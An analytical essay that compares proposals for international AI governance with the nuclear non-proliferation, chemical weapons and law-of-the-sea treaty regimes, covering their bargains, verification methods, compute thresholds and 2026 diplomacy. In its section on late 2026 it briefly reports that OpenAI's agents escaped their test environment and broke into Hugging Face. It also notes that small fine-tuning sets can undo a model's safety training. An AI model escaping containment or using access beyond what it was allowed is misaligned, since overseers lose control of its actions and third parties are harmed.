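# AI governance and the treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the sea

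## The three treaty systems and the AI proposals that cite them

Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) across borders use existing treaties as models. They usually cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors who check that states comply with it. Others cite the ban on chemical weapons, or the law of the sea and the safety rules for ships. Each of these is a treaty regime, meaning a treaty together with the organisation, rules and practices that carry it out. The nuclear regime is meant to limit nuclear weapons to a few states while spreading civil nuclear technology, whereas the chemical regime abolishes a class of weapon for everybody. The maritime regime mostly sets the terms on which a very large, lawful industry operates, and bans comparatively little.

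### What the treaties cover

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise not to pass weapons on, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel neither confirms nor denies having them.

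The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which is older than the NPT, carries out the treaty's inspections. The legal scholar Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, traces the agency back to a failed proposal. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a new international organisation with exclusive control of atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the running of power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and refused. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite, which was to spread the materials and know-how widely in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb. Governments signed the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect the following July.

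The agency's mandate still includes both halves of Eisenhower's idea. It promotes nuclear energy and nuclear medicine, and it uses accounting, surveillance and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also publishes non-binding safety standards. Chesterman notes that governments rely on these standards when they write their own rules, and that states turned some of this guidance into treaties after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

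The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is younger than the NPT and simpler in outline. States began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The same rule applies to all members, with no equivalent of the NPT's five privileged states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance by inspecting ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites, since many of the relevant chemicals have civil uses. *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, by its director-general, Arias (2025), reports 193 member states and more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of that declared stock in July 2023. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the convention, and Israel signed without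 ratifying it.

People use "maritime law" to mean two separate things. One is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which states adopted in 1982 and which took effect in 1994. It is something like a constitution for the oceans. It sets how far a coastal state's waters extend (12 nautical miles for the territorial sea, up to 200 for exclusive rights to fish and minerals), who may sail through them, and which government has authority over a ship on the high seas. That is ordinarily the flag state, where the ship is registered. UNCLOS has about 170 parties, not including the United States. No single body runs it. A tribunal in Hamburg hears disputes, an authority in Jamaica handles deep seabed mining, and a commission of scientists reviews claims to the continental shelf.

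States also negotiate many technical rules for shipping at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London. Its founding convention dates from 1948 and took effect in 1958, and it has more than 170 member states, including the United States. The best-known IMO treaties are SOLAS, on the safety of life at sea, and MARPOL, on pollution. They cover matters such as lifeboats, fire doors, hull construction and fuel. The IMO has no inspectors who board ships. Flag states certify their own vessels, and the countries whose ports those vessels enter can also inspect them, a practice known as port state control.

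UNCLOS obliges flag states to follow generally accepted international rules on safety and pollution, and in practice these are mostly the IMO's. But AI proposals that invoke UNCLOS borrow its way of dividing up jurisdiction, while those that invoke the IMO borrow its technical standards and certificates. A writer who uses the word "maritime" could mean either.

### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the model does well at a task, such as predicting the next word in a text. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing.

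A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some writers also include danger in the definition. The peace researcher Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, follows earlier work in using "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. The definition matters for a treaty because the set of most capable models changes every few months, and a rule that covers only dangerous models requires someone to test for danger.

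Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip at full speed would need over three hundred years to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand chips running at a more realistic 40% of their top speed would need about a month. Training at this scale therefore requires a building full of expensive hardware, which is a large part of why treaty drafters focus on compute when critics object that AI is intangible.

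### The "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an international AI agency like the one for atomic energy is older than ChatGPT. Chesterman proposed a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency in April 2021, after finding the alternatives unsatisfactory. Other scholars had suggested copying ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, but Chesterman thought its technical remit was too narrow. Canada and France had announced a panel in 2018 modelled on the UN's climate science panel. It ended up with a secretariat at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in Chesterman's reading it owed more to a wish to exclude China than to concern for efficient management.

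The IAEA appealed to Chesterman because its founders had been open about the role of power. It offered nuclear technology to states without the bomb and left the nuclear states' advantage in place. The AI version would borrow its explicit bargain, its limited authority with graduated enforcement, and its organisational structure. It would police a few "red lines", including ones on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable. Industry would still write most ordinary standards. Chesterman acknowledged that the timing was poor, describing both the United States and China as especially wary of constraint by outside bodies.

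The idea spread beyond law journals two years later, in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. Within days, Altman and OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post arguing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They proposed an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only above some threshold of capability or compute. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

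The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, had called for an international AI safety body in May of the same year. The group's chair at the time, former Irish president Mary Robinson, repeated the call in 2024 and looked forward to bold recommendations from the UN's expert advisory body on AI. In their report that September, the experts did not recommend founding an agency for the time being, preferring a scientific panel and regular talks between governments.

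Miotti (2023) drafted a stricter treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would have banned the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute, with negotiations to follow on an agency to enforce the ban. The treaty would have stopped the superintelligence projects that Altman's agency would have supervised.

The historian Röhrlich, who has written a book on the IAEA, is cautious in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* about the lessons people draw from the agency's history. Röhrlich finds the usual story too simple, in which the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people who built the nuclear order believed they could not prevent the spread, and the first international authority took more than a decade to set up. Eisenhower's proposal was also an effort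 to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses. Röhrlich adds that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, and that states drew it by negotiating. This counts against the sceptics, who often say that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none.

By 2026 the comparison had become common in opinion pages. Miotti (2026), now head of the campaign group ControlAI, returned to the subject that June in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in *Persuasion*. It proposes a "trust but verify" agreement and argues that governments could monitor compliance because advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, requires a large, traceable industrial process. If anyone outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would respond with export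 controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti concedes that within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could shrink the process until nobody can detect it.

In September Robinson returned to the theme with Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü's involvement gives the argument some weight, because few people have run an inspectorate that oversaw the destruction of an entire class of weapons.

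### Does the comparison help?

By 2025, enough scholars had drawn lessons from nuclear history for Hatz to review their work as a literature. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with nuclear terms, then followed up the reference lists. Hatz kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

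Hatz sorts studies that compare AI with nuclear technology by the problem they address. Some cover the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed control plans of the 1940s. A recurring question is whether secrecy works. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and concludes that no AI developer should postpone safety research in the hope of a secure lead. Others concern strategy between rival powers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from racing to build superintelligence because the others could sabotage the attempt. Work on domestic safety rules is more recent and more optimistic. It draws on the regulation of nuclear power plants, where an operator may have to show that risks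 stay below a set level before going ahead.

The remaining group concerns international institutions and often cites the IAEA. Most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits: the real IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, companies rather than governments are building it, and no event has produced agreement about the danger. Many authors conclude that no single institution should be copied, and several recommend combining functions from a number of them. Other precedents come from civil aviation, climate science and finance. The CWC is cited mainly in discussions of military AI, and shipping is hardly ever cited.

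Hatz nonetheless defends the comparison, arguing that most of its uses in scholarship do not require the two technologies to be alike. It gives scholars a developed vocabulary for deterrence and stability. It also provides warnings, such as the 1946 plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And it makes radical ideas respectable, since serious people once proposed putting all atomic energy under international ownership. On this view, even differences between the technologies can be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

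This seems right, but the sample of 43 would have excluded any writer who thought the comparison worthless and therefore offered no nuclear case and no recommendation. The review is good evidence of what people who like the analogy use it for, but not that it leads them to better policies. Hatz also grants that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and many of the public calls seem to propose direct transfer.

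In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and examines three dimensions that earlier critics had neglected: command and control, the meaning of safety in the two fields, and the Manhattan Project framing. The command-and-control parallel is between the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies, who decide as individuals whether to release a model. Gibbons finds this useful up to a point because it draws attention to how much power one person holds. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority to strike first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. The parallel fails because the harm comes about differently. A missile kills within half an hour of the order, whereas a released model does its damage later,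 when other people use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons also have no counterpart to releasing a general-purpose capability to the public.

The Manhattan Project framing has more direct consequences. Gibbons cites a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a comparison with a wartime crash programme works against that. The complaint is fair, but it applies much more to the Manhattan Project than to the IAEA, and a government could drop the first as a model and keep the second.

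In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objected that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, the nuclear specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent work, and that international frameworks come after it.

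### Blueprint, proof and parts

Some of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the analogy is clear. A treaty can be cited as a model, as proof that agreement is possible, or as a source of individual provisions. An objection that defeats one of these uses may not affect the others.

Using a treaty as a blueprint means building the same institution for a new technology. Chesterman's proposed agency comes closest to this, and "an IAEA for AI" suggests it to most listeners, whatever the speaker intends. A blueprint requires the two cases to match in nearly everything the institution depends on, so the many differences listed in Hatz's review seriously weaken this approach. Röhrlich's history adds a problem that would remain even if the technologies were alike. States adopted the nuclear instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available, so copying the whole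 IAEA would also mean copying the compromises of the 1950s.

Using a treaty only to prove that agreement is possible requires much less. A single case of rivals accepting limits on something dangerous and valuable disproves the claim that they never do. Robinson and Üzümcü argue this way, and so does Miotti, who answers pessimism about China by recalling that people were also pessimistic about non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That example is weaker than it looks, because the NPT took effect only in 1970, after a quarter of a century of that restraint, and it governs who may have the bomb rather than its use. The CWC is a better example, since it applies one rule to all 193 member states and the declared stockpile no longer exists. Even so, a success shows only that agreement is possible, and the same history includes the 1946 plan,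 which collapsed.

Drafters also borrow a particular device from a treaty, such as a way of counting, a kind of inspection or a voting rule, and leave the rest. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the nuclear order was never a single treaty. The IAEA, the NPT and the START agreement on American and Soviet arsenals came out of separate negotiations between 1956 and 1991. A companion page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, claims only that the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties offer "some precedent" for verifying compliance, which is about all that borrowing a device requires.

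A provision borrowed from a treaty can work differently in an AI agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that would cover any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would have an Executive Council, a technical body under a Director-General, and challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations). The OPCW has all of these, under nearly the same names. But under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. In MIRI's draft, the council must approve the inspection by unanimous consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

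## Why states join: the bargains behind each treaty

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto that weakens its inspections, but powerful states often want a concession of that kind before they sign. Joining a treaty is voluntary, so a government joins if it expects other states' promises, or some separate reward, to be worth more than the freedom it gives up. The nuclear, chemical and maritime treaties reward their members in different ways, and those differences matter for getting both the United States and China into an AI treaty.

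### The nuclear bargain

Members of the NPT without nuclear weapons give up the right to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, Article IV gives them an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear technology and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states gave up little by promising not to pass weapons on, since they had little wish to do so.

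The disarmament promise has no deadline and requires negotiation rather than a result, so it is hard to tell when a state has broken it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its advisory opinions are not binding. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and cuts each made alone. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

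The states without nuclear weapons once had more leverage. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. They could have made each further term depend on progress towards disarmament, but they extended the treaty indefinitely in return for a set of principles, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East.

Civil nuclear technology is a more tangible reward, but it cannot explain why nearly every country joined. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants. Many others get help from the IAEA with radiotherapy, crop breeding or pest control, which is useful but seems a small return for renouncing nuclear weapons. A better explanation is that most countries gave up very little by joining. Few could have built a bomb, and each gained if its neighbours promised not to. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but they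 had American protection and came under American pressure. Even so, Japan took six years to ratify.

The offer of civil technology has also had unintended results. India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which eventually cut off most nuclear trade with states that refused full safeguards. In 2008 the group exempted India, which could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Access to civil technology is a much weaker reason to join the treaty when a state can get it without joining.

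### Chemical weapons: one rule for everybody

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention gives up chemical weapons and opens its chemical industry to inspection, and every other member does the same. It also gains a right to assistance if someone attacks it with chemical weapons, and members agree not to restrict one another's peaceful chemical trade.

This equality nearly had an exception. During the negotiations, the United States wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. That would have restored, at least temporarily, the NPT's division between states that may have the weapon and states that may not. President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991. By then Washington and Moscow had already agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, and both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An equal ban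 is easier to accept when the strongest states can do without the weapon, but most governments with frontier AI companies do not think they can do without AI.

The convention also gives states a reason to join by restricting chemical sales to those that stay out. Since 2000, members have been barred from selling non-members any chemical on the two stricter of the convention's three lists. They may sell chemicals on the third list only if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful. Although ratification would subject American chemical companies to inspections, their trade association lobbied the Senate for it, warning that staying out could cost the industry as much as $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

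The trade limits have not brought every state into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt refuses to join as long as Israel stays outside the NPT, and North Korea has little chemical trade to lose.

### The law of the sea as a package deal

The states that negotiated UNCLOS wanted different things, so they put everything into one text that each had to accept or reject as a whole. UNCLOS allows almost no reservations, which states normally use to exempt themselves from clauses they dislike. Coastal states got 12-mile territorial seas and 200-mile economic zones. The wider territorial seas would cover more than a hundred straits, and the naval powers accepted them in exchange for a right of passage that extends to submarines and aircraft. Landlocked countries got access to the sea across their neighbours' territory.

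Developing countries got a stake in the minerals of the deep seabed. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that the few countries with the right technology would carve up the ocean floor, and proposed treating it as the "common heritage of mankind". The main attraction was nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Under the 1982 text, no state could claim any of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A mining company would propose two sites of equal estimated value to the International Seabed Authority, which would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners would also have to sell the Enterprise their technology if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Limits on output would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

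President Reagan refused to sign. His administration objected to the forced sale of technology, the limits on output, the lack of an assured American voice in the Authority's decisions, and the possibility that other members could later amend the seabed rules without the Senate's consent. At the conference's vote in April 1982, 130 states voted in favour and only four against (the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela). But Britain and West Germany also declined to sign.

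Many of the companies able to mine the seabed came from countries that had not joined, so the other states reopened the terms. A supplementary agreement in 1994 removed the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on output. Under it, the Enterprise would start through joint ventures, without money from members, and the United States would have a reserved seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrialised countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on it or on UNCLOS. American opponents object to the payments that members owe on oil and gas from the outer continental shelf. They also argue that the country already has its navigation rights under customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

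In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences for mining the international seabed under an American statute of 1980. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within a week. The International Seabed Authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts but no permit for commercial mining, because its members had not agreed on the rules. China said that the American order violated international law. In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The developing countries had given up most of their seabed terms to bring the United States into the treaty, but it has not joined and is now taking applications to mine outside it.

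### What an AI treaty could offer

Chesterman's proposed agency would offer states AI technology in exchange for restraint, much as Eisenhower offered reactors. That technology would most likely be advanced chips, since few countries have them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those countries offered the processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such processors, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. By another estimate in the paper, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%.

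*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced chips as an incentive for states to regulate AI. It separates two functions that most people combine when they call for an "IAEA for AI". An International AI Agency would have a double mandate, like the IAEA. It would promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, and monitor whether countries were regulating frontier AI to an agreed standard. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, the "NPT for AI", would provide the incentive by barring states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulatory regimes.

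Each government would make the same exchange with its own companies. A company would have to notify its government before a frontier training run, explain how it protects the weights from theft, report its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time, governments could also require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips it needed. Belfield expects these rules to affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power.

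Belfield makes a good argument that chip suppliers would have more leverage than suppliers of nuclear equipment ever had. Each type of dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Belfield grants that the scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

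Despite its nickname, the Secure Chips Agreement has terms closer to the CWC's than to the NPT's. Any state that regulates can buy chips, and the agreement does not permanently divide countries into those that may have frontier AI and those that may not. The inequality comes from another of Belfield's institutions, a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield thinks such a project could be more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single country or by technology companies alone, and leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. China would therefore be asked to accept inspection while its main rival led the joint project. China also has its own chip industry, so the offer of imports is worth less to it than to almost any other country.

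Smaller countries have more to gain from chips, and Gomes mainly considers what they do when they cannot get them. The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and adapt. For countries without the hardware to train their own systems, these models are among the few ways to have AI that a foreign provider cannot switch off. Gomes argues that restricting the models without offering an alternative moves the risk elsewhere, because users turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules. Smugglers also get around restrictions on chips. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

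Gomes compares three possible regimes. Restriction on its own produces the evasion just described. Restriction combined with cheap access to monitored cloud computing would keep more users where auditors can see them, though not those determined to hide. Gomes prefers a third regime, in which model weights circulate widely and special chips enforce the conditions of use. The chips would attest to what kind of work they were running and could limit any work they could not verify. An international institution with a role similar to the IAEA's would probably have to back this arrangement. Poorer countries would benefit because they would hold the weights themselves.

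Gomes's own evidence suggests that many models would escape the arrangement. Free programs already run compressed models on ordinary consumer computers, which have no such hardware. The paper also cites experiments in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine a model's safety training. Gomes is right that the same attack worked on a closed model whose owner let customers retrain it, so keeping the weights closed doesn't fully solve the problem either. But the owner of a closed model can stop customers retraining it, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the weights. Conditional access could work for large systems that need a data centre, but it would have little effect on small models.

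A treaty's reward can keep members compliant after they join only if others can withdraw it. Access to a model over the internet meets this requirement, but for the same reason a government might not want its hospitals or army to depend on it. A recipient would welcome the model's weights, but handing them over would leave the other members with no further leverage. Chips fall between the two. They keep working after a dispute, but they age quickly, and a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying them. Chips also raise the same problem as the Canadian reactor, because a chip supplied for medical research will train other models just as well.

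### Companies own the technology

The five nuclear-weapon states own their warheads, but the American government does not own the models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it could not simply promise foreign countries access to them.

This problem is manageable for the restraint half of a bargain. The CWC requires its members to pass national laws that bind private companies, and such laws now cover chemical manufacturers in nearly every country. Similar laws could bind AI developers.

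Sharing the technology is harder, as the seabed precedent shows. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention required private mining companies to sell their technology to an international competitor. The United States treated this as a reason to stay out, and the provision was dropped in 1994, before any mining had begun. A clause that required AI companies to hand over weights would meet at least as much resistance, because the weights are worth much more. Governments could instead buy access for other countries, or make subsidised access a condition of a licence at home. They could also tax frontier companies and distribute the money, as the seabed regime planned to do with royalties. All of these options would let companies keep their secrets, but taxpayers or shareholders in the richest countries would have to pay every year in return for other countries' restraint.

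### Would a treaty freeze the hierarchy?

India has long called the NPT discriminatory, and an Indian minister writing after the country's 1998 tests described the system as "nuclear apartheid". The treaty created a permanent legal distinction between states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 and all others. Critics can fairly say that an AI treaty signed in the 2020s would give the United States and China a similar permanent legal privilege, whether it drew the line by date, compute or existing licences.

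A similar bargain may be harder to strike for AI. Germany and Japan were able to forgo nuclear weapons and still become two of the richest countries in the world, because nuclear weapons are of no use for running an economy. Advanced AI may be useful for almost everything. A country that agreed to stay behind the frontier might therefore accept a lower income and a weaker army as well as forgoing a weapon, and it would rely on its rivals to share what they had promised. The nuclear powers' record on their Article VI promise to pursue disarmament gives it little reason to trust them.

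Supporters of a treaty can reply that the hierarchy already exists. Nobody negotiated the American share of the world's AI computing power, and without an agreement the leading countries have no obligations to the others. A treaty can at least impose duties on the leading countries. It can also avoid the NPT's form. Miotti's compute cap, like the CWC, would apply to every country.

I find this reply convincing only for a treaty that restrains the leaders. An equal ban on future systems would still leave today's leaders with the best existing models and most of the chips, but they would also give up the most, since only they are close to building what it forbids. If the treaty instead licenses a few companies to continue under supervision and bars others from starting, the critics are right about its effect, however good the supervision is. The 1995 decision on the NPT suggests a partial remedy.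 Countries that accept an inferior position for the sake of safety could insist on a treaty that expires, so that the leaders have to ask them to renew it.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The diplomacy of autumn 2026 followed accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

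On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, and a day later the total was 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The leaders wanted mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

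Most signatories were European, and neither the United States nor China joined, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Like the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, the appeal therefore lacks the countries with the most to give up. It may still be useful as a statement of what the other countries would want from a bargain.

The UN Security Council met on 23 September, at France's invitation, for its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents, and standards that would not entrench the leading companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Two days earlier, OpenAI had called for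 a US-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). It is hard to see what China would gain by joining on those terms.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. His other requests, which were close to Altman's, were for common testing standards, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Both executives promised to slow down when safety required it. ABC News noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

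The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further than either. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* proposes requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, as companies do in aviation or nuclear energy. Bengio also proposed that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, a rule that would apply equally to all, like the CWC's.

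*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports the governments' replies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI in a speech to the General Assembly the day before. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. China sounded more willing than the United States, though Fu did not commit it to anything specific.

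When Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he said they would hold important discussions on AI, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Neither was reported to have proposed inspections, limits or an exchange. By 30 September, AI executives had signed a voluntary, "morally binding" accord to police themselves after a White House meeting, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

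On 9 November the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed the Paris Call. The countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing results that are not sensitive. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have a means of shutting down models within their control. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion.

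Companies do not sign the NPT or the CWC, but it made sense for them to sign the declaration in Paris because they own the models. However, the declaration does not reward those who comply or penalize those who stay out. The signatories did commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems, building on existing arrangements. They left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

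Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. That would be very fast by the standards of the three older regimes. The United States had also told the Security Council in September that it did not want a global regulator.

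## What is being controlled: fissile material, listed chemicals and computing power

Any framework of the kind Guterres asked for would have to define what it controls. That definition determines who has to report, what inspectors look for and what counts as a violation. The nuclear regime defines what it controls by substance and weight. The chemical regime also lists substances, but its ban depends on how someone intends to use them. Most AI treaty drafts measure the computing power used to train a model.

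### Kilograms of plutonium and uranium

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium in large, expensive plants. Safeguards concentrate on the material because it is still hard to get, while the basic design of a simple bomb has been public for decades.

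IAEA inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of that isotope. Below 20% the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment before use. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use these estimates to decide how quickly they need to detect a loss.

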